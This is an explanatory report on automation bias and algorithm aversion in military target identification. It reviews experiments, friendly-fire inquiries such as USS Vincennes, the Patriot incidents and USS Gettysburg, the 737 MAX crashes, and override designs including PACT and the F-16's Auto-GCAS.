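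Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. The only clue was how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 70% of the time and an independent aid that is right 90% of the time will disagree on 34% of cases with two possible answers, or about four cases in 12. A guessing aid will disagree on about six. Few people would notice that difference, so the experiment shows how much people trust a machine when they have no record of its performance. A fighter pilot may also lack such a record for a newly updated classifier.

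The robot's appearance made little difference to how often participants changed their answers. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when the adviser was a machine that answered through a text box. Participants who rated the adviser more intelligent reversed their answers more often. On average, the online group thought the adviser was better at the task than they were.

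Holbrook and colleagues point out that the memory task was useful for creating doubt but did not resemble military targeting. A trained crew would have other sources to consult, so the results don't imply that pilots would reverse two thirds of their identifications. They do show that telling people a machine is fallible, and that the final decision is theirs, may do little to keep them from being swayed by its advice.

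### Choosing a missile or a unit to attack

Recommending an attack involves choosing a weapon as well as a target. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, examines how to choose which missile already in flight to redirect to a new target. The U.S. Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that commanders could retarget in flight, and expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike. An operator had to consider which missiles could arrive in time, which carried a suitable warhead, and what would be lost by diverting one from its original target.

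The researchers gave 64 trained students a paper version of the display. Each student made one decision with only the data and one with circles that ranked the available missiles. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the software could not take account of intelligence they had received. Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the ranking, but they were significantly less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

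This is limited evidence of automation bias. The wrong ranking came with extra intelligence that students had to work into their decision, which could have made the problem harder even without a recommendation. Each student also made only one decision with the aid. Still, the experiment reproduces a common military situation, in which the operator has information that the software lacks. In response to the results, the designers had the software find the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose among them without a recommendation.

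Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared information aids with decision advice in 2007. Their 18 participants matched friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated command task. One aid supplied information relevant to the choice. Three others gave advice, which ranged from a ranked list of every pairing to a single best choice. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

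Participants decided faster with correct help than when they did the task by hand. When an aid that was right 80% of the time was wrong, decision advice reduced their accuracy more than information did. As with the command displays for icing, people had less to check when they received a finished recommendation. At 60% reliability, both kinds of help reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

A later experiment, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, also used an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants were slower and less accurate when the aid was wrong. The delay suggests that some noticed a problem but could not resolve it.

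### Refusing a machine's strike recommendation

Experiments on approving strikes have found the opposite problem, a reluctance to rely on AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system used in targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced this aversion.

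Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

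If participants did not know how reliable the software or the human officer was, they might reasonably have wanted more evidence from the less familiar source. Greater distrust of the software is therefore not necessarily algorithm aversion. Greater willingness to approve strikes after an explanation also does not show that people approved the right ones. Testing that would require both lawful and unlawful targets and a count of each kind of mistake.

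People may also accept a machine's facts but reject its advice on what to do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Several participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and one called the system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Similarly, a pilot might accept a system's report that a building contains a weapons store but reject its recommendation to bomb the building.

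In other cases people may hardly use the aid. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, ran shoot-or-don't-shoot simulations in 2024 with and without software that labels objects on a screen. The software made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where people felt confident in what they could see. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre also concludes that people may sometimes ignore an aid's data. This is reassuring if the aid is wrong, but a good aid may fail to prevent mistakes by confident soldiers.

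### Why the results differ

Some of the results look further apart than they are because researchers counted changed answers differently. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed 23% of their answers after advice, but that includes trials in which the adviser agreed with the first answer. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments reversed 58% to 67% of their answers when the adviser disagreed. If the advice in Horowitz and Kahn's study contradicted people about half the time, and they rarely changed an answer after agreement, they changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements. That is still lower than Holbrook's figures, but the difference is much smaller.

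Task difficulty probably explains some of the remaining difference. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared, while West Point cadets could compare a picture with a guide. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also found that automation influenced people more when a task was difficult. Relying more on automation can be sensible when people would guess poorly without it, but it becomes dangerous when the case is difficult for the machine too, as with a distant aircraft that gives both the pilot and the software little information.

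**The reliability of advice** gives people good reason to follow it, but they may then miss its rare errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People may follow a larger share of a more reliable aid's wrong advice and still make fewer errors in total. For example, suppose crews follow 40% of the wrong advice from an aid that errs 20 times in 100, and 80% from one that errs five times in 100. For every 100 recommendations, they make eight errors of commission with the first aid and four with the second.

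Random advice gives researchers many wrong recommendations to study, but it also makes any habit of following advice look worse than it would with a good aid. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong is therefore weak evidence of whether a crew would do better with an aid that is right 95% of the time.

**Time pressure** encourages people to use automation, though it may not change how they think. *Effects of Time Pressure*, an experiment on missile strike planning by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, found that planners with less time used automation significantly more often, as expected, but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies. In the aircraft survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect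 of time pressure.

Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill. They still often followed the robot's advice, perhaps because the researchers had told them that sparing enemies would also cost civilian lives, so holding fire was not a safe choice. An officer approving a planned strike, by contrast, can often refuse and ask for more information. Reluctance to kill can't fully explain the Israeli results, though, because participants approved more strikes when the advice came from a human.

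### Answering before seeing the advice

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants did this in both the aircraft tests and the drone experiments. Those experiments cannot show how much it helps, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. But Holbrook's participants still switched to the machine's answer in most disagreements, so committing first is not enough by itself.

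Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice given only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But deliberation is only useful if the person has something to think about, so another ten seconds would not have helped a participant who had forgotten the symbol.

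When a person has separate evidence, answering before seeing the software's advice preserves it. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common, a pilot working alone is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 66% of contacts, and their shared answer is right about 95.5% of the time (0.63 / 0.66). When they disagree, the software is right only 79% of the time (0.27 / 0.34). Under the earlier firing threshold of about 95%, the pilot can fire when both identify an enemy but should hold fire when they disagree.

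If the pilot sees the software's answer first and always adopts it, 90% of identifications will be right, but nothing will show which ones are doubtful. If the pilot answers first, a disagreement with the software signals that the case needs checking. This helps even though the pilot is less accurate than the software, and even if the pilot never persuades anyone that the software is wrong.

In a cockpit, this requires a display that can show the evidence about a contact before identifying it. The software might first show the contact's height, speed, origin and transponder replies, then its label once the pilot has made an assessment. This takes time, so it suits planning a strike or tracking a distant contact better than evading a missile.

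Committing to an answer can also make people defend it. A fair test would randomly assign crews to answer before or after seeing the label, then measure how often they caught wrong advice, how often they rejected good advice and how long they took.

### Training as a remedy

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they do not show that training caused the difference. Cadets had chosen a military career and passed a selective admission process. They were also better at the task, which gave them less reason to change their answers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested or conscientious than the rest.

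In the adjusted model, general background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did trust in AI or practice scores. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, people with more of it should have done better within each group. The measure may have been too crude to show this, since familiarity with chatbots is very different from knowing when an aircraft classifier fails. Whatever protected the cadets, the results don't support assuming that a general AI course would protect other officers.

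Training on a particular system has a clearer purpose. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system and warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Crews could be tested on whether they recognise the conditions in which the software performs poorly, and then on whether they act on that knowledge when it gives a plausible but wrong label.

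Some evidence suggests that people need to see a decision aid fail before they check its advice carefully. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues tested 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. However, a fighter pilot has less time to check advice than a plant operator does.

Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator experiment is more relevant to aircrew, but it did not test training. A useful trial would randomly assign serving crews to ordinary practice or to practice with realistic software errors, then test them weeks later on errors they had not seen. Most of the advice in that test should be correct, because crews drilled mainly on failures may learn to reject all advice.

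## Investigations of shoot-downs and crashes

People in the experiments knew that nobody would die if they chose wrongly. Official inquiries into shoot-downs and crashes describe crews in real danger, often with faulty equipment, and investigators could usually recover the system's recorded data. Most of these crews were on ships or at missile batteries, but like the pilot in the opening example, they had to decide whether a contact on a screen was an enemy. The cases can be compared by what the system showed, what people believed, how long they had to decide, whether they could override the system, and what the inquiry concluded.

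### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a U.S. Navy system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which recovered Aegis data showing that the airliner had climbed steadily after take-off and sent a civilian transponder code.

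The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. They had reasons to expect an attack. According to CSET, the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence suggested an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. One sailor also reported a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left.

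The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned that the aircraft might be a threat. He was free to refuse, but the displays made it hard to check what his crew told him. The large screens in front of him showed the position of contacts but not their altitude. Sailors read altitude as a number on smaller screens and had to compare readings taken some seconds apart, in the middle of a gun battle, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

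The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the information it gave them. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. The Navy's findings support a narrower reading, in which the crew misread the evidence, because Aegis supplied the correct height and transponder code but sailors assigned the identity. Teaching officers to trust the system more would not have helped much if it had given them no identification to trust, but a clear sign that the aircraft was climbing might have.

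### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot, the U.S. Army's ground-based air defence system, made the opposite mistake by acting on wrong classifications. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

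The Patriot's operators therefore believed that a missile was heading towards them. They queried the contact using IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code, and got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF, which the crew had thought was working normally. The Patriot's operators did not know either that this main safeguard against friendly fire had failed.

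According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could have refused, and waiting would probably have been enough, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that thinks it is the target has a strong reason not to wait. The rules of engagement also allowed the operators to fire in self-defence, and their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms.

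The American and British inquiries emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news report on the American investigation, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and said that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board cited the transponder along with the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. Both accounts can be right, because if the crew followed the rules and still killed two allies, the rules had largely determined the decision beforehand.

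On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery misclassified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Breaking Defense points out that the Army had already introduced new safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes how those measures failed. The crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the threat was real. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had removed the override without meaning to approve a shot.

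In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

Because aircraft far outnumbered missiles, even a low error rate could have made most of Patriot's missile labels wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If Patriot had detected all nine attacks and mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false labels and nine correct ones, so a missile label would have been right 18% of the time. At that rate, firing on the label alone would have been the wrong choice even if killing a friendly crew were no worse than letting a missile through.

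That calculation is only a guide, since a ballistic missile usually looks quite different from an aircraft on radar, and attacks are not spread evenly over a month. The actual record was better but still poor. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 11 launches.

According to CSET, the Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot's performance found a chain of human and machine failures, and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as badly suited to the mission. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces such failures back to how the armed forces buy and develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed nobody would run the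 computer for that long. The people who could have prevented the failure by restarting the machine did not understand the fault.

### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Patriot and Aegis can both identify a contact by set rules, recommend that a person engage it, or fire automatically unless a person stops them. CSET argues that the US Army and Navy nevertheless developed opposite habits in using these similar functions. The entries on who decides also draw on the accident inquiries.

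| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Guidance from 2002 told crews to fight in automatic engagement mode | Crews switch automatic functions on separately, and can still identify contacts by hand |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
| Who decides | In the Tornado case, a battery crew acting under self-defence rules | The ship's captain, after several qualified sailors have worked on the identification |

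The Army chose this default because, according to its guidance, a crew has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The earlier calculation about missile defence supports such a default when real missiles are common and a mistaken shot does little harm. Many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq in 2003, and neither condition held.

In some of the 2003 incidents, however, CSET says Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged operators to trust it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. If so, requiring the crew to approve each attack, instead of only letting them stop one, changes little until they can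 also judge whether the system has identified the track correctly.

The Navy's habits also had a weakness. Just after warning that the equipment might be faulty, the 1991 manual advised crews who received no IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that was properly sceptical of the equipment could therefore still fire on a contact because they had received no reply.

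CSET cautiously concludes that neither approach is safe from accidents. The comparison can't support much more, because it covers a handful of shoot-downs by two services with different missions. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from default settings and how much from the threats each service faced.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

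Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports from the Navy's 152-page investigation that the ship's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". People on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They then mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group. The news accounts don't establish whether a sailor or the software first identified the jets as missiles, so this is not a clear case of automation bias.

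The crew's more basic error was to believe that IFF and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working properly. The investigation blamed this "expectation and false belief." Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know it was down.

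A crew that does not know about such a fault can badly misjudge what a missing reply means. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from an enemy missile. No reply then multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 100. If faulty equipment gets a reply from only half of friendly aircraft, no reply merely doubles the odds. Starting from a 10% chance that the contact is hostile, a crew that trusts the faulty equipment would put the chance at 92%, when the evidence supports only 18%. A warning that IFF was unreliable would have helped the Gettysburg's crew more than any figure displayed beside the contact that assumed IFF was working.

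Other sources of information were also weak at the time. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Its captain was surprised to learn that the group had reassigned strike aircraft to air defence, and he called his superiors to object.

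The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. The captain could have held fire, and others could have challenged him, but someone who knew better had to reach him in time, and a delay by anyone passing on the warning or order would delay the override. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Yet the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

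The investigators held the captain responsible and judged his decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him, but added that his team had been unable to help him regain his grasp of the situation. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that action at several levels could have prevented the shoot-down. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a shorter official summary, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", but does not mention the faulty equipment.

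The omission could mislead other crews. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. Better teamwork would have given the Gettysburg's captain more chances to hear that he was wrong, but it would not have helped another cruiser's crew learn that their own IFF had the same fault.

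### Shoot-downs in the 2026 war with Iran

Official accounts confirm two further cases but so far answer very few of the same questions. On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) also attributes the three losses to friendly fire.

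Central Command did not say what shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If they are right, this case most closely resembles the opening example. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) asks why the F/A-18 pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing, since both aircraft types carry IFF.

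Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, describes another explanation, given on Iranian state television by three pilots who said they had caused the confusion by flying two old F-5 fighters into Kuwait. Real intruders would have made any unknown contact more likely to be hostile, and a mistake more understandable. But the pilots' account is weak evidence, because they were claiming credit for the losses on their own government's television.

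On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Central Command gave a preliminary assessment of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot ejected and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Iran's armed forces said that a second F-16 had fired by mistake, while an Iranian news agency gave a different account. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the aircraft directly.

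"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the pilot believed a false label, ignored a correct one, or selected the wrong contact by hand. Each would need a quite different remedy. Until the findings of the full investigation are available, the case is evidence only that the problem persists between aircraft of the same air force.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an override that crews could not use in time comes from civil aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Boeing had moved the engines, which changed how the 737 flew, and added flight-control software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the older model so that airlines could avoid extensive retraining.

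On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS then adjusted the tailplane to push the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. The same false reading set off a stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air pilots therefore faced what looked like several separate problems, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

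The crew had about 11 minutes. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switch on his control column. Two other switches would have stopped it altogether by cutting power to the motor that moved the tailplane, but he never used them. To know to use them, he would have had to recognise that a single function was causing the repeated dives.

After that crash, Boeing and the American regulator told airlines which switches to use. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. The crew restored electric power to move the tailplane, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Lack of information explains the first accident better than the second, because the second crew knew of the override but used it too late to prevent the crash.

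The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and stop it promptly, but had not tested them with all the alerts that a failed sensor would set off. A military override needs to be tested with the false alarms that a fault would produce, and with crews who do not know beforehand what has failed.

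CSET notes that Boeing's design philosophy makes the pilot the final authority, while Airbus builds in limits that the pilot cannot exceed. Boeing's approach did not save the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed.

### Older software and missing successes

None of the documented cases is known to have involved machine learning in the decision that went wrong. Patriot and Aegis classified contacts by rules that people had written, and War on the Rocks says the 737 MAX software was not true AI. The official accounts of the 2026 shoot-downs do not mention what software, if any, identified the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that similar errors could now be hidden in training data. That would make an inquiry harder, because the British board could name the Patriot criteria that the Tornado had met, but investigators may find no such rule in a trained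 network.

The cases also can't show how often people make mistakes, because inquiries follow accidents. Suppose one crew sees 20 false missile labels and fires on two of them, while another sees three and fires on one. Investigators will have two accidents from the first crew and one from the second, although the first rejected 90% of the false labels and the second only 67%. A service that wanted to know which crew had the better training or displays would also need to count the false labels each crew rejected.

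Hindsight also distorts judgements of the crew. Fogarty's team knew that the aircraft was an airliner and could study its recorded heights in order. The crew saw them one at a time, among many other contacts, and had to decide which ones mattered. Someone reading the file can easily conclude that the crew ignored the obvious. A fairer test would give the same displays to crews who do not know the outcome.

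Even a successful override may go largely unrecorded. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They used the switches that cut power to the tailplane motor and continued safely to Jakarta. Their maintenance log entry mentioned some of the alerts but not the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Investigators reconstructed the earlier flight only because the aircraft later crashed.

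## Override controls in fielded aircraft and flight tests

The pilots who landed the faulty Lion Air jet safely the day before it crashed found the right switches in time. Whether another crew could do the same depends partly on how designers divide the work between people and machine. The design with the longest military record is a system that takes control away from F-16 pilots, most of whom have welcomed it.

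### Four kinds of control

Suppose a fighter's software detects a missile battery ahead and works out a route around it. Under management by consent, the display shows the new route, the pilot checks it and presses a button to accept it, and the autopilot follows it. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft stays on its original route towards the battery.

Under management by exception, the display shows a new route with a countdown, and the aircraft turns when the countdown ends unless the pilot cancels. The countdown is useful only if it lasts longer than the pilot needs to notice the message, judge the route and press the cancel button. If those steps take four, five and one seconds, the pilot needs ten seconds in total, and an eight-second countdown is too short.

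Choosing when to step in is also hard. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle only exceptions. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence that anything was wrong, but waiting for evidence left them little time to fix the problem.

A pilot can also authorise a task in advance. Before take-off, the pilot might allow the aircraft to make any detour of up to 20 kilometres that stays clear of a border, without further approval. The pilot has more time to think on the ground than in flight, but knows less about what will happen.

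An immediate disconnect is a switch that returns control to the pilot whatever the software is doing. It is quick, and the pilot can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. But it does not undo what the software has already done, so the pilot may take over an aircraft in a steep dive.

### Approving more than the pilot has noticed

Requiring the pilot's consent looks like the safest arrangement because nothing happens until the pilot agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this arrangement with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a conflict in which either the instruction set incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately.

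Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out an instruction incorrectly, and were most likely to miss such an error when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot who accepts a new runway might not notice that the software has also removed a height limit from the route.

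Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. The experiment shows that trained crews can consent to a plan without knowing what it contains. It can't show how often pilots would reject a sound plan, because every descent contained a conflict.

A display could list every change that an approval will cause, though the pilot would need time to read it. Such a list would also matter for weapons, because a single "approve attack" button may cover a target, an aim point, a weapon and a flight path, and a pilot who checks only the target approves the rest without checking it. An override button helps pilots intervene, but it doesn't help them instruct or monitor the automation. In a review of research for U.S. Air Force transport aircraft, Olson points out that automation creates new opportunities for error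 in all three tasks.

### Tasks the pilot authorises before take-off

*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes a British system called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). It came out of the Cognitive Cockpit, a Ministry of Defence research project on helping fast-jet pilots. PACT has six levels, mostly named after army terms for kinds of support.

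| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, at call | Advises when the pilot requests it | Decides and acts |
| 2, advisory | Advises | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
| 3, in support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Acts on its advice unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action if necessary |
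| 5, automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Before the flight, the pilot chooses a level for each task, and Taylor and colleagues call this choice a contract. The pilot can change the level in flight by voice, on a touch screen or with buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change it, but only under rules the pilot has accepted.

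The project's demonstration included a contract for releasing chaff, the metallic material that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The default level was automatic, but it could fall to 4, 2 or 0 under certain conditions, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remained. This is sensible because a wasted release matters more when the aircraft is running out of chaff. The system also stored the reasons for each possible change, so the pilot could look them up.

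A contract can cover only the situations that the pilot and designers have foreseen. The pilot must also remember which level is active, and this is harder if the level can change during a fight. Before a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, its crew readied the launchers while the system was still in automatic mode. The British team's 2001 demonstration of a prototype could not show how often pilots would make a similar mistake in combat.

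Taylor and colleagues also wanted to use PACT to rescue pilots who were unconscious or had lost their sense of which way was up. The computer would estimate the pilot's condition from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls. But they expected these signs to be weak in the most dangerous kind of disorientation, in which the pilot feels fine and behaves normally. American engineers built a rescue system that relies instead on the aircraft's path towards the ground, which gives much clearer evidence.

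### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots who fly a working aircraft into the ground have usually lost track of where they are or lost consciousness in a hard turn. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Engineers tried six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and the warnings often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

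In 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, and draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover at that moment.
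4. If that recovery path is about to touch the profile, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is safe, the system returns control to the pilot.

The system bases its calculation on the escape path, so a pilot can dive steeply at a target without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull out. Earlier warning systems used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a fast, steep dive needs much more room than a shallow one.

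Pilots flew towards terrain at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, to help determine how long the system should wait before acting. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, so that researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Air Force Magazine reports that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a failure to do so is evidence that something is wrong.

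Waiting until just before the last chance to recover keeps false activations rare. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives, and in one of them the pilot is unconscious. A system that took control five seconds before the last chance to recover might interrupt 1,000 dives, nearly all by pilots who were about to pull up. A system that waited until half a second before it might interrupt only two.

The designers ranked three rules for the system: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions, in that order. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots annoyed by such warnings may switch the system off, and it then cannot protect them. The designers accepted that it would miss some crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98% of accidents like those in the historical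 record.

### An override that a disoriented pilot can't trigger by accident

Pilots wanted final authority over the aircraft, so the team testing an early version in an experimental F-16 at first let them override the system completely. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the team changed its mind after testing because a wrong stick movement lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude during a recovery.

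The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs, which bank the aircraft and swing its nose sideways. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the wing's stall limit. To stop the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This made it unlikely that a confused pilot would disrupt the recovery with a small movement, while still letting an alert pilot end it.

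The first pilot saved by the version in service pulled 7 g instead of the automatic 5 g, and so recovered at a higher altitude than the system would have alone. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes a related function that lets pilots start a recovery themselves, which would suit someone who realises they are disoriented and wants the aircraft to level itself.

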